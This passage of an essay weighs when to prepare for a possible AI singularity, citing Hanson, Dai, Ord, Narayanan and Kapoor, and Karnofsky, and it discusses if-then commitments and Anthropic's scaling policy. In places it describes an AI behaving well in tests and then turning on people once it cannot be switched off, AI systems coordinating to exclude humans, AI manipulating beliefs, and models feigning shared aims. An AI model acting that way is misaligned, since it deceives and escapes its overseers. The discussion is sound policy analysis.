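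There is convincing reason to think that people can identify some problems early, but solving them may depend much more on the details of the system. Alexander wanted only to understand the general problems well enough that engineers would not have to start with them in a crisis.

He also gave reasons not to leave the work to later researchers, who would know more about AI. One is that their evidence could mislead them. An AI ordered to make peace might negotiate while people can still switch it off, then use force once they can't. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this a treacherous turn. Tests on the weaker system would suggest the design was safe. This is a good reason to develop some theory before relying on tests, but the theory may not have to come decades earlier.

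Alexander's other reasons depend more on the date. Human-level AI might turn into superintelligence within days or months, leaving no time for trial and error. Even without such a jump, the median forecast in a survey of AI researchers was 2040, only 25 years away at the time. Philosophers had spent about 345 years on Pascal's Wager, a puzzle about tiny chances of enormous rewards, without finding a general solution.

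### Urgency without a sudden takeoff

The economist Robin Hanson thought that the best argument for urgency was still "foom", an intelligence explosion in which a single AI quickly takes over the world. In *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, drafted in 2017, Wei Dai listed four others, any one of which could be enough to justify urgency.

- People may lose their property if AI systems become much more capable than they are, even if many systems share power.
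- Alignment will probably make AI more expensive to design and run. If the first human-level systems are not aligned, aligned ones may never catch up.
- AI systems may take control of the economy at a pace that is slow for them but fast for humans, leaving little time to solve alignment.
- Superintelligent systems could change people's beliefs and values through propaganda or clever arguments. Someone without an equally capable, aligned AI may have no defence.

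In all four cases, people may see the change coming and still have too little time. Hanson replied that resources usually matter more than time in solving a problem. If there will be a warning, people can save and grow their resources, then spend them once they know what they are dealing with. He thought a few people should watch for signs of trouble in the meantime.

Other participants doubted that money could easily replace time. One guessed that a software project's output grows in proportion to the time spent on it, but only with the logarithm of the number of programmers. By this formula, it would take ten billion programmers to do in one year what ten programmers do in ten. That number is only a rough illustration of how badly a late rush could fail if people cannot divide the work. The same participant added that a problem needing a single breakthrough may be different, because each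 additional small team has its own chance of finding it.

Dai pointed out that alignment research lacked talented people more than it lacked money. A researcher who does something else today does not add to the number of researchers available later. Donors who save their money until the warning signs are clear may find that others are already offering plenty.

Dai also made the strongest claim for starting early, however distant the date. Dai argued that the safest approaches to alignment seem to require answers to hard philosophical problems, and that these may take a century even if people start now, so starting with ten years' warning would be hopeless. Hanson doubted that such answers would be much use, and expected the useful work to begin once people could see what the systems were like. They disagreed partly about whether alignment is a philosophical problem or an engineering one.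 *Which questions can't we punt?* mostly favours waiting, but it gives Dai some support by suggesting that understanding how minds of vastly different abilities can live together may take so long that someone has to begin now.

### If the transition is a century away

Someone who is sure that the singularity is 100 years away can ignore many of these arguments for now. A treaty that takes ten years to negotiate can wait for decades. Today's officials will not be in power when the transition comes, and software that helps them use current AI models will be obsolete. An agreement to share power with rivals can also wait, because nobody will know who is going to win for a long time, and an agreement made today would have to outlast many governments. All these arguments depend on at least a reasonable chance that the singularity will come within the lead time. Someone whose best guess is a century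 may still see a 10% chance of it happening in the next 20 years, and would then have some reason to prepare for an early transition.

The argument about problems that arrive before superintelligence depends on when those problems arrive. Someone can expect superintelligence in a century and still think that within ten years AI will be good enough to help a small group seize a country. They have as much reason to guard against this as someone who expects superintelligence next decade.

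A weaker form of the argument from precedents also holds. Diplomats may write the next space treaty soon whatever happens in AI, but its rules would have to last. A rule with a 1% chance of lapsing each year has a 37% chance of lasting a century. If the yearly chance of lapsing is 3%, the chance of lasting a century falls to 5%.

Whether research should start now or later depends largely on whether money can speed it up. Savings that earn 3% a year above inflation grow more than tenfold in 80 years, so a donor who wants to pay for engineering or large experiments should probably wait. Savings help much less when each generation of researchers has to build on the work of the last. If Dai is right about the philosophical problems, a century is barely enough time. Even so, that would justify a small group of thinkers, closer to Chalmers's hundred researchers than to Jones's budgets.

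Even this argument fails if strong AI is far enough in the future. A participant in *SSC Discussion* imagined someone who is 99% sure that humanity will destroy itself before it builds strong AI, and who gives strong AI less than a 1% chance of arriving before the year 3000. This person can agree with Alexander about what will happen if humanity survives and still reasonably decide not to worry about AI now. Even Dai's philosophical problems might take less than a thousand years to solve, so work on them might not need to start yet.

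## The view that most preparation should wait

Hanson's answer to Dai was part of a broader argument for leaving most preparation to people who live closer to the transition. He made this argument most fully in a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. He agreed that AI will eventually be a large part of the world and that people should then put a fair amount of effort into dealing with it. But he thought that people should usually wait until a problem has appeared in some substantial form, and that anyone who wants to start earlier has to explain why AI is an exception.

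### What people will know later

Hanson argued that waiting lets savings grow and also gives people time to learn. In 2019 nobody knew what structure advanced AI would have, how it would fit into the economy or on what terms people would buy it.

Hanson asked his interviewers to imagine people in the year 1000 trying to deal with nuclear war, social media addiction or police invasions of privacy. He thought it would have been absurd for them to build a field of research on nuclear war. A field takes time to build, but he thought the work should start about that long before somebody needs it, and that starting ten or a thousand times too early was crazy.

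This analogy can't persuade someone who expects the transition within decades, because it depends on AI being far away. Hanson put human-level AI at least a century off, and perhaps several, mainly because experienced researchers reported slow progress on the problems they knew best. He distrusted surveys that gave earlier dates. Researchers asked when most people would lose their jobs to machines gave dates about twice as distant as when asked when machines could do almost everything, though the two events should come close together. The survey that Sarma and colleagues cite has a similar gap. This is a good reason to doubt the earlier dates, but it doesn't show that the later ones are right.

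Another of Hanson's arguments depends less on the date. He says engineers can anticipate accidents that never happen, but only if they have a detailed design. Before building a nuclear plant, for example, they consider everything that could go wrong, and every pair of things, and then change the design. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022), Hanson added that knowing how systems do concrete tasks has usually been the key to controlling them. An article in the magazine Noema makes a similar point about policy. People can debate the near-term harms of facial recognition or fake videos, but the unknowns grow so quickly further into the future that planning around longer forecasts is impractical.

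The need for a detailed design is a strong objection to early engineering work, but a weaker one to an agreement between rivals to share power, since they can negotiate without knowing how the winning system will work. Hanson accepted that countries sometimes do well to sign a treaty before either side builds a weapon. He mostly doubted that AI would require anything of this kind before people could see concrete signs of the problem.

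### Nearsightedness and its exceptions

In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, the philosopher Toby Ord argued that the further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take, how likely it is and what would help. Suppose a researcher spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safer. They might later learn that AI was not the greatest danger, that a different part of the problem mattered more, or that other AI researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord's rough guess was that specific research done in 2014 could quite plausibly be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

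Ord did not conclude that people should do nothing in the meantime. The essay describes four effects that favour early work:

- Course setting is work that changes the direction of a larger effort. If people are training the wrong kind of specialist, they lose less by finding out in the first year than in the twentieth.
- Self-improvement is a lasting gain in what a person or organisation can do. A degree is worth more at the start of a career because there are more years in which to use it.
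- Growth increases the resources available later. Money in the stock market might buy twice as much labour in two or three decades. Ord thought that an hour spent recruiting people to a young movement could produce a hundred hours of later work.
- Serial depth is the number of stages that people have to complete one after another. Builders cannot put up the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth, however many of them there are.

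Ord was least sure about serial depth, or how much of the work has to be done in sequence. The examples he knew from business suggested starting only a couple of years early, but Dai thought the philosophical problems might need a century.

Ord advised spending the next decade mainly on the first three kinds of work and leaving most research on specific risks until later. Some early research would still be useful if it showed whether a risk was credible, gave the subject academic standing or kept a movement's supporters interested. These exceptions are so broad that a researcher could use them to justify almost any project. Twelve years later, readers of the Effective Altruism Forum were still debating whether the movement should have invested more in growth.

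Hanson thought it was too early even for growth. Much of this disagreement comes from the dates they assumed. Ord was working from a survey of 174 experts whose median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading researchers. If a field starts 30 years early, many of its founders can still be around when the work becomes urgent, but generations of researchers have to keep a field going without a concrete system to study if it starts two centuries early. Ord's timeline remains fairly long. In July 2026 he told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that artificial general intelligence could easily be more than a decade away, and that AI improving itself probably won't set off an intelligence explosion.

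### Saving for a transition that may come early

Ord's numbers can be used to test Hanson's advice to save. Suppose a donor can pay for specific research now, or invest the money and buy twice as much research in 25 years. Research now has its full value if the transition comes within 25 years, but only a tenth of that value if it comes later. The savings are useless in the first case, but in the second they buy two units of fully effective research for every unit the donor could have bought today. If *e* is the chance of an early transition, saving is better when

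2 × (1 − *e*) > *e* + 0.1 × (1 − *e*).

This is true whenever *e* is below about 66%. If Ord's guess is right and research is equally useful in both cases, even someone who thinks an early transition is slightly more likely than not should save. But it's doubtful that research is equally useful, because few people will have worked on the problem if the transition comes early, so each additional researcher could make more of a difference.

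Hanson's critics mostly think that *e* is high. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* (2023) accepts Hanson's point that people in 1500 could have done little to control the organisations and weapons of the twentieth century, but argues that superintelligence is likely within a decade or two, so the right time to start may already have come or gone. In a LessWrong discussion, *Linkpost Robin Hanson Why Not Wait On AI Risk*, one participant expected the decisive events around 2027 or 2028 and a singularity around 2030, which would be too soon for a fund that matures in 25 years to help.

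Saving also depends on somebody spending the money in time and on the right things. If there is only a 50% chance of this, the threshold for *e* falls from 66% to 47%. If the chance is 10%, the threshold is 9%, so a fairly small chance of an early transition favours research now. A private foundation with clear instructions might spend the money as intended. A government that postpones a programme usually doesn't put the money aside, so a later government has to find the money again.

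Hanson's own example of computer security suggests that people may not act even when experts warn them. He thought that experts in that field describe the dangers cautiously and roughly correctly, but that most firms ignore their warnings because they have more immediate business concerns.

### The controls that already exist

Hanson expected future generations to rely on more than savings. Since at least 2017 he has argued that firms, cities and nations are already more powerful than individual people, and in a sense more intelligent, but that law, competition, social norms and politics keep them mostly under control. In his 2022 essay he applies this argument to AI, imagining many competing suppliers whose systems improve gradually and replace people one task at a time.

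If a taxi firm's scheduling system stopped sending cars to waiting passengers, the firm would quickly notice and replace it. An AI that ran a whole company or army might stop obeying its owners and do more damage before they could cut off its supplies. But human managers and generals sometimes disobey too, and Hanson saw no reason to worry more about a coup by an AI than about one by humans. Outsiders usually have little to fear when someone loses control of a firm. Where the risk to outsiders is greater, as with cars or planes, the owners can carry liability insurance.

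Insurance is a weak answer to the largest losses. No insurer can compensate the victims of human extinction, and a company could not pay for a catastrophe that destroyed the courts and the financial system. Hanson's case therefore depends on competition keeping each loss small compared with the rest of the world.

Some participants in the LessWrong discussion argued that competition could fail to protect humans even without a sudden jump in AI ability. European powers fought one another constantly, yet still divided much of Africa and Asia among themselves. A local ruler who relied on European rivalries for protection would have been badly mistaken. Rival AI systems might likewise compete with each other while agreeing to exclude humans, who would be less and less useful as allies. Another participant doubted that AI systems would naturally form such a coalition, since humans will build them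 and put each one to work for a particular owner.

Weaker groups have sometimes survived among competing powers and sometimes not, so history gives some support to both sides. But the possibility of a coalition weakens Hanson's claim that early preparation is urgent only if one system could suddenly overtake the rest. Still, a gradual danger is a reason to start now only if, as one participant pointed out, there is something useful to do now that is better than saving the money. Hanson made the same distinction in 2019, when he said the researcher Paul Christiano's arguments might show that the consequences of AI would be especially bad, but not that people had to work on the problem far ahead of time.

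### Why a sudden explosion would change the answer

Hanson accepted an exception for "foom", a scenario in which a single innovation makes one small project's AI more powerful than the rest of the world within hours or months. Nobody could do much once this had begun, and nobody knows when it would begin, so any useful preparation would have to come early. Hanson thought this argument was perfectly plausible for anyone who believed in the scenario, but that many people overestimated its probability.

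His reason depends on how "lumpy" progress is, meaning how much of it comes in a few large steps. Suppose two people both expect human-level AI in 200 years on average. The first thinks it depends on a single breakthrough that is equally likely in any year, which implies a half-percent chance next year and about a 10% chance in the next 20 years. The second thinks it will take many small steps, so the date might be off by 10% in either direction. The second person's estimate makes the chance in the next 20 years practically zero, so only the first has a strong reason to prepare now.

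Hanson's evidence for small steps came from other kinds of innovation. The most cited papers receive only a small share of all citations, and this pattern is much the same in every academic field. The speed and energy efficiency of the best locomotives have risen fairly smoothly since about 1800, and the biggest jumps made up a small part of the total gain. He accepted that AlphaGo, the Go program, was a large step, but thought it no larger than others in the previous 70 years of computing.

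This is reasonable evidence against a single breakthrough but weaker evidence about speed. A long series of small steps can still be fast if AI systems take each step more quickly than the last. Citations also measure how much attention researchers give to an idea, which may be a poor measure of how much it adds to a system's abilities. Hanson said he would change his mind if experiments showed that a better overall design could make a system 10 or 100 times better, rather than 10%.

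Hanson thought superintelligence was possible and that change could be fast. In a 2023 post that *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes, he predicted that sometime in the next few centuries the world economy would probably go through a transition lasting about a decade, most likely because of AI. After that, the economy might double every few months, compared with every 15 years now. This would count as a singularity in the ordinary sense. But Hanson thought a decade would be plenty of time for standard testing to reveal whether AI systems were following their owners' goals.

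Hanson also did not think superintelligence was new in principle. In a commentary on Chalmers, he argued that rising IQ scores and cultural development would eventually produce it anyway. Chalmers replied that IQ scores rise by about three points per decade, or only 90 points in 300 years. Hanson also pointed out that every generation has lost control of the world to successors with different values. So in his view, the duty to prepare early depends on the probability of one kind of transition, and someone could be certain that superintelligence will arrive and still have little duty to prepare now.

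Hanson considered this kind of transition unlikely partly because it requires many things at once. The project must keep its innovation from rivals. Its system must coordinate its own enormous operations, pursue goals of its own, and behave well in tests but very differently afterwards, without anyone noticing in time. If these were five independent conditions with a 50% chance each, the probability of all five would be about 3%. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* replies in effect that they are not independent, because a sufficiently intelligent system could build its own economy, coordinate itself and easily become an agent. If the first condition guaranteed the others, the probability would be 50%. Much of the disagreement is about whether intelligence brings the other abilities with it.

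A commenter on that post objected that critics can't cite a system's superintelligence to explain why its owners missed its early growth, because it was not yet superintelligent then. Another replied that the owners might miss it for ordinary reasons. This commenter said that developers in 2023 had no good way to measure dangerous abilities and no automatic way to halt training when a system reached them. Even a developer that stopped would have to solve the remaining problems before a rival caught up.

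### How much work is enough

Hanson thought a few people should work on a problem even when it is too early for most to do so, because somebody has to know the subject well enough to judge whether it is still too early. He said a dozen people could be fine. For thinking in general terms about what might go wrong, he thought 100 would probably be enough, and perhaps even 10. This is close to Chalmers's hundred researchers, though Chalmers was arguing that people should take the singularity more seriously and Hanson that they should spend less time on it.

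Hanson worried less about the number of researchers than about the much larger number of people who think about the future in their spare time. He wanted them to divide their attention among possible futures roughly in proportion to probability, with some extra weight for extreme consequences. If 1,000 people did this and a sudden explosion had a 2% chance, about 20 of them would think about it, or 100 if they gave it five times the usual weight. He wanted this extra weight to be modest because people can't tell how extreme a scenario is, or how much they could influence it, until they have explored it.

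He also thought too much early warning could do harm. Enthusiasts had been saying for 50 years that it was time to colonise space, so people might not believe it when the time came. The public could also grow tired of warnings about AI. A hundred experts could be believed if they said there was a small chance of danger, but they could not control what 100,000 enthusiastic followers said.

Instead, Hanson suggested a system for tracking progress, so that people would know when to begin. He had studied 20 years of ratings of automation in about 800 types of American jobs. About 25 fairly mundane job features accounted for half of the differences in the ratings, and this had changed little over the period. A break in the pattern might indicate that AI was having a new effect. But Hanson acknowledged that such data track AI's actual effects on work, not its extreme possibilities. They would give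 little warning of a sudden explosion, which might begin inside one company before it affected employment.

His public view was similar in June 2023. *Can We Stop Runaway AI* (2023), George Mason University's short notice of a *New Yorker* article, reports him as saying that people worried too much about the singularity and that AI would not be able "to push a button and destroy the universe."

### If something else comes first

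There may also be less reason to prepare for a distant singularity if something else will change the world first. In *My personal cruxes for working on AI safety* (2020), a talk to students at Stanford, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris said that AI safety would not be important if AI were 500 years away and whole-brain emulation or nanotechnology were coming in 20. The same would be true if another existential risk might arrive in 20 years and AI would definitely take more than 100. Shlegeris did not expect either scenario. He worked on AI safety partly because he thought AI could plausibly arrive within 50 years and be the next thing to transform the world.

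He called an event a "big deal" if it would be foolish to make concrete plans that extend past it. Someone who knew that aliens would invade next year would not bother with a five-year plan. If such an upheaval has a 2% chance of happening each year, the chance of avoiding one is 67% over the next 20 years but only 13% over a century. Detailed work on a singularity 100 years away would therefore probably be designed for a world that no longer existed, even if the predicted date was correct.

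In *Singularity and Inevitable Doom* (2013), the philosopher Jesse Prinz replied to Chalmers that if the argument for a singularity were sound, one would probably have happened already. Superintelligent beings would have created many simulated worlds, and humans would probably be living in one of them. By Chalmers's account, Prinz then suggested that these beings would destroy humanity before it could build machines that threatened them. Preparing for life after the singularity would therefore be pointless, because humanity would never reach it. Prinz thought Chalmers's reasoning was flawed, and he made this argument partly to show where that reasoning led.

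Chalmers answered that superintelligent beings would probably run millions of simulations at once without watching them, to collect statistics at the end. They might also be able to keep anything dangerous from getting out, so they would not need to destroy the simulated worlds. Prinz's more ordinary suggestion, that disease, environmental destruction or weapons may destroy humanity first, matters more in practice. Chalmers could accept it, because he had claimed only that a singularity will happen if nothing prevents it. But someone deciding what to work on has to consider what might prevent it, and may do more good by working on those threats.

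The roboticist Alan Winfield (2014), in *We should not be privileging the singularity hypothesis*, worried that the singularity was already distracting people from climate change and bioterrorism. He compared the singularity to faster-than-light travel. After hearing enough nightmare scenarios about the misuse of such travel, people might want to stop all research on it at once, without asking why they should expect anyone to invent it. Winfield's warning about vivid stories is fair, but human-level AI, unlike faster-than-light travel, doesn't conflict with well-established physics.

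Other upheavals also reduce the value of waiting. A fund for a singularity in the next century has to survive the same wars, pandemics and political collapses as a research programme, and its trustees may need to spend the money on one of these crises. Someone who expects a dangerous century before the singularity therefore has reason to spend at least part of the money now on the nearer dangers, since the rest will be useless if humanity doesn't survive them.

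## The view that we owe only measures that pay off anyway, or that start on a trigger

Hanson and his critics both need a view on when a singularity might come before they can decide what to do. Other writers look for measures that make sense whoever is right about the date. Some measures may be worth taking for their ordinary benefits alone. Others need not start until AI systems reach a level of ability agreed on in advance.

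### Rubin's beneficial precaution

Rubin starts with policymakers who can't tell whether to believe the specialists who expect a singularity soon or those who call it science fiction, because research in most technical fields has become incomprehensible to outsiders. He defines a singularity as the point at which machines design, build and operate other machines. If it comes when society is unprepared, he expects inequality to soar, much of the workforce to become unemployable, and the disruption to be severe enough to destroy democracy.

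Rubin advises adopting measures that would at least soften this crisis and that, in the meantime, bring immediate benefits or do only minor harm. Under precautionary principles, people should act against serious threats before anyone has established their probability. Rubin's rule also limits how much harm the action may do. He thinks that renewable energy, mass transit and intelligent buildings would have met this standard while specialists were still arguing about climate change.

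The basic test subtracts ordinary benefits from the cost, so a programme that pays for itself passes at any probability of a transition, as long as it wouldn't make the transition worse. Whether a programme with a small net cost passes still depends on the probability, but only slightly. Suppose the $5 billion programme in the earlier example also brought $4.9 billion of ordinary benefits, leaving a net cost of $100 million. It would then be worth having if the chance of a transition was above 0.1%, rather than 5%.

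Rubin gives three examples for the singularity, and they meet the standard to different degrees.

Retraining unemployed people for service jobs helps now if it gets them into work sooner than they would have managed alone. In a singularity, it would help only until service jobs were automated too. If that happened a few years after other jobs were automated, the same people would need retraining again, and there might be no jobs left to train for.

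More money for the arts and other fulfilling pursuits also brings benefits straight away, and it would give people without jobs something worthwhile to do. But it would not replace their wages, so it would do little about the inequality that Rubin thinks would threaten democracy. Governments could expand arts funding fairly quickly, which weakens the case for doing it before anyone knows whether a singularity is coming.

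Education that prepares people for leisure as well as work takes much longer. A child who starts school at five and leaves at 18 takes 13 years to go through a new curriculum, so this example most needs an early start. It is also the most likely to do harm if no singularity comes, because the extra lessons may displace vocational ones. Pupils would still get some use from the extra lessons in their free time and retirement, so the harm could be minor, depending on what the school drops.

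All three examples deal with unemployment. They would do almost nothing to stop an AI system from escaping human control or a small group from using AI to seize a country. Someone who mainly fears these outcomes could accept Rubin's rule but want different measures.

The rule also doesn't settle how much to spend. A retraining scheme may first take people who benefit greatly, and later people who would have found work anyway. Once the ordinary benefits of another place no longer cover its cost, the case for funding it depends once again on the probability of a singularity.

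### Resilience

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader case for such measures in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the economy gradually, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, but want policies that would still be useful if they are wrong.

Proponents of this view reject the expected-value approach because they think nobody has good grounds for the probabilities. An insurer can price a car policy from records of past accidents, and a poker player can work out the odds from the rules of the game. Forecasters of an AI catastrophe have no comparable records or models, so they rely on personal judgment, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. It may also be unclear whether a policy would reduce the danger or increase it.

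Narayanan and Kapoor also have a political reason, which is that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Licensing AI developers therefore needs a stronger justification than funding defensive research, even if someone calculates that both would do equal good.

Their alternative is resilience, the capacity of a society to deal with harm. It involves acting beforehand to limit the damage that accidents, attacks or sudden advances in AI would cause. They sort the measures into four groups:

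- protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labour markets
- building the capacity to respond, through research on AI risks, transparency rules for developers and technical expertise in government
- direct defences that would help whatever happens in AI, such as early warning systems, reporting of harmful incidents and protection for whistleblowers
- promoting competition among developers, open release of models and a variety of regulators.

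They call the first three groups "no regret" policies. They admit that the last could make a superintelligence harder to control, but recommend pursuing it cautiously and being ready to change course. This fits badly with their rule that policies should be harmless if the assumptions behind them fail, because a government that stops encouraging open releases still can't recall a model that thousands of people have already copied.

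The other three groups have support from people with very different forecasts. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* rejects the comparison with past technologies, but its author thinks the policy conclusions may be correct, partly because slowing down defensive technology would be especially dangerous if AI is advancing fast. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner takes the possibility of rapid progress seriously but still prefers resilience to strict limits on who can have powerful models. This agreement is good evidence that the strategy doesn't depend on expecting slow progress, at least where the danger is people misusing AI.

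It is weaker evidence about a singularity. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will begin to improve itself within two to ten years, and that the resulting models will be capable enough to invalidate any calculation about what AI can't do. A whistleblower law might still expose a reckless company before this happened, but fair labour markets and a free press would do much less to restrain a hostile superintelligence once it existed.

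Narayanan and Kapoor restated their case in 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. They compare AI with nuclear weapons, which governments have been able to restrict, at enormous cost, partly because enriched uranium is hard to obtain. AI has no equivalent bottleneck. They estimate that models anyone can download are only months behind the best ones, so restrictions would gain a few months at most. They would rather governments helped schools, hospitals and power grids find weaknesses in their software, and screened orders for synthetic DNA. These measures would also protect against attackers who don't use AI.

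Kapoor and Narayanan's main historical example is computer security. Companies learned to deal with internet worms by paying people to report flaws, testing software automatically and distributing fixes faster, without restricting access to computers. They concede that this took time, and that for a while 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites and search engines. Society could recover from those attacks and learn from them, but it may not be able to do so after a much larger one.

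They also admit that governments have neglected resilience. When they wrote, they had not yet seen concrete federal action in the United States even on measures that both sides supported, such as transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety research. They blame a political system in which many bodies have to cooperate and many can block a decision. So a measure can pay for itself and still take a lot of political effort, which a government may have to divert from something else.

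### When a no-regret measure is the wrong choice

A measure that pays off anyway can be a mistake if it takes the place of a better one. Suppose a government has $5 billion and can fund either a retraining scheme or a research programme on controlling superintelligent AI. The research programme is useful only if a transition comes, in which case it prevents an expected loss of $100 billion, as in the earlier example. Retraining brings a net gain of $1 billion without a transition and $10 billion with one. The table shows all values in billions of dollars, after costs.

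| Choice | No transition | Transition | Expected value if the chance is 5% | Expected value if the chance is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Retraining | +1 | +10 | +1.45 | +1.9 |
| Research on control | −5 | +95 | 0 | +5 |

Retraining is the better choice at 5%, the research is better at 10%, and the two are equal at about 6.6%. Even at 10%, the research will probably turn out to have been unnecessary, and critics will be able to say that the $5 billion achieved nothing, which nobody will ever be able to say about the retraining.

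Ord objects to choosing plans to avoid this kind of embarrassment. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (80,000 Hours, 2026) includes, among the mistakes he often sees in thinking about AI timelines, choosing the plan that minimises regret over the one that does the most good. His example, in 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, is writing a book, which he thinks takes about five years to produce its benefits. If transformative AI arrived while the publisher was typesetting the manuscript, he would bitterly regret the time he had spent. But, as with early research that AI may make redundant, a 50% chance that AI arrives too soon only halves the book's expected value, and a slow project can still be much better than a quick one.

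Ord was criticising people who avoid slow projects because AI might arrive first, not people who favour measures like Rubin's. His reasoning also applies to a government that refuses to pay for research on control only because it would look foolish if no singularity came.

The name "no regret" can also mislead. In decision theory, regret is the difference between what a choice achieves and what the best available choice would have achieved. If no transition comes, retraining is the best choice in the table, so the government's regret is zero. If one does come, retraining yields $10 billion of value when the government could have had $95 billion, so its regret is $85 billion. With the research, the largest possible regret is $6 billion, because if no transition comes the government loses $5 billion when it could have gained $1 billion from retraining. A government that wanted to minimize its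 largest possible regret would therefore choose the research.

A government that funds only the retraining is making the choice that is best if the chance of a transition is below 6.6%, whether or not it names a number. This weakens one reply Narayanan and Kapoor could make, that the table is no use to a real government because nobody can tell a 5% chance from a 10% one. Their doubt about which policies do harm is a stronger reply. If there is a one in three chance that the research would do as much damage in a transition as it would otherwise prevent, its expected benefit falls to a third, and retraining is better unless the chance of a transition is above about 25%.

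None of this counts against doing what pays off anyway. With $10 billion, the government in the example should fund both programmes at 10%. But it is a mistake to think that we owe nothing else. A preparation that is useful only in a singularity can't pass Rubin's test unless it is very cheap, however much good it would do if one came. Some measures are useful with or without a singularity, such as better protection against the theft of AI models, which would help against criminals now and against more dangerous thefts later, but there may not be enough of these measures.

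### Agreeing on a threshold instead of a date

Research on control is a poor bet at low probabilities because the government pays before it knows whether it will need the results. A conditional commitment postpones most of the cost. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea in 2023, describes it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Under such a commitment, if an AI model has a certain capability, the developer must have certain safeguards in place, and must delay releasing or developing the model until they are.

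Karnofsky's main example is a model that could replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. The commitment starts when a model can give an attacker with no specialist knowledge a substantial chance of success, a capability he calls a tripwire. He suggests a chance of more than 10% for someone with a college education, about $50,000 and six months. The developer may then release the model only if determined users reliably fail to get such advice from the released version. It must also store the model so securely that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that can't meet both conditions should not release the model or even keep it.

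People who disagree about dates can accept the same commitment because each expects it to cost a different amount. Suppose that testing the models costs $20 million and the safeguards would cost $1 billion. Someone who thinks there is a 1% chance that any model will reach the tripwire expects to spend $30 million. Someone who puts the chance at 90% expects to spend $920 million, but also thinks the safeguards will almost certainly be necessary. They don't have to settle who is right, but they do have to agree on what counts as the capability, how to test for it and which safeguards would be enough.

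Testing is the hardest of these. The ideal experiment would be to give amateurs a model and see whether they could make a weapon, but that would be far too dangerous. Researchers can ask people to do similar laboratory work with harmless materials, but this is slow and expensive. Most tests are much easier than the real task, such as answering questions about biology. A model that fails them is probably well below the tripwire, but passing them doesn't show that a model has reached it. Karnofsky therefore suggests that developers leave a margin by acting when a model seems to be getting close.

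Karnofsky also acknowledges that conditional commitments suit a few large disasters better than harms that build up from many small incidents. *AI as Normal Technology* partly addresses these more diffuse risks, since resilience has an important role in them, according to the later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. Karnofsky doubts that voluntary commitments will keep companies from racing towards large profits, and expects that governments will eventually have to enforce the commitments. Until then, he would let a company abandon its commitment if a rival without one was close to building more capable models.

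The promise to delay makes dates matter less. If safeguards take three years to develop and a model reaches the tripwire in one, a developer that keeps the promise loses two years of business but exposes nobody to the danger. Without that promise, the safeguards have to be ready before the model reaches the tripwire, so somebody has to predict when that will be.

### How one developer's triggers have worked

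The AI company Anthropic published the first policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks. Anthropic (2026) reports that the policy led it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. It put stricter safeguards into effect in May 2025, at a reasonable cost. California, New York and the European Union have also begun to require developers to publish safety frameworks. This is evidence that conditional commitments can lead to preparation, though it comes mostly from the company that made them.

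The thresholds were less successful. Anthropic had hoped that when a model crossed one, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act, but its models entered what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". They passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, which was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Anthropic introduced the safeguards as a precaution, but its uncertainty made it harder to persuade others to act.

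Safeguards for later thresholds also looked impossible for a company to achieve alone. A RAND report on protecting AI models describes security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies.

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The version in force since July, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), includes a threshold close to the start of an intelligence explosion. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company also treats the threshold as crossed if AI progress has doubled in speed, or the company expects it to, and automated research is a plausible cause. If a measure of AI development normally grows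 ninefold in a year, doubling the speed means two years' progress in one, or 81-fold growth.

At this point, Anthropic plans to have ambitious security research under way, keep complete records of its important AI development work and use AI to search them for signs of trouble. It recommends a much more demanding standard for the industry, under which developers would have to make a strong argument that even users with the backing of a powerful state, or a company's own chief executive, could not use the models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic will not promise to meet this standard alone. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. Some of its commitments apply if it can be confident that its competitors are doing the same, and it clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should.

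The person who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy accepted in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that some people would be upset. Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, but the post held the company responsible for giving people the impression that it had bound itself to pause. In the LessWrong discussion of the post, a participant who had written about if-then commitments said they were always meant to work mainly through government policy. Another thought it would be odd to promise a delay "if needed" and mean only if other companies delayed too. GovAI concluded that it was better for the company to be honest about these limits than to leave promises in the policy that it would not keep, but worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

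*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues more generally that someone writing a commitment in 2020 might have called for a pause if AI showed what looked like deception or pretended to share its developers' aims. AI models have now done such things, or come close, and companies have carried on. This is a fair warning that people may explain away a threshold when they reach it. But they may instead have learned that the threshold was badly chosen, and a commitment worded this loosely gives them no way to tell which has happened.

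The threshold for automated research may be especially hard to apply. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of this threshold, but said that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. So people who disagree about how fast AI is advancing may also disagree about whether a model has crossed the threshold.

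## Duties that do not follow expected value

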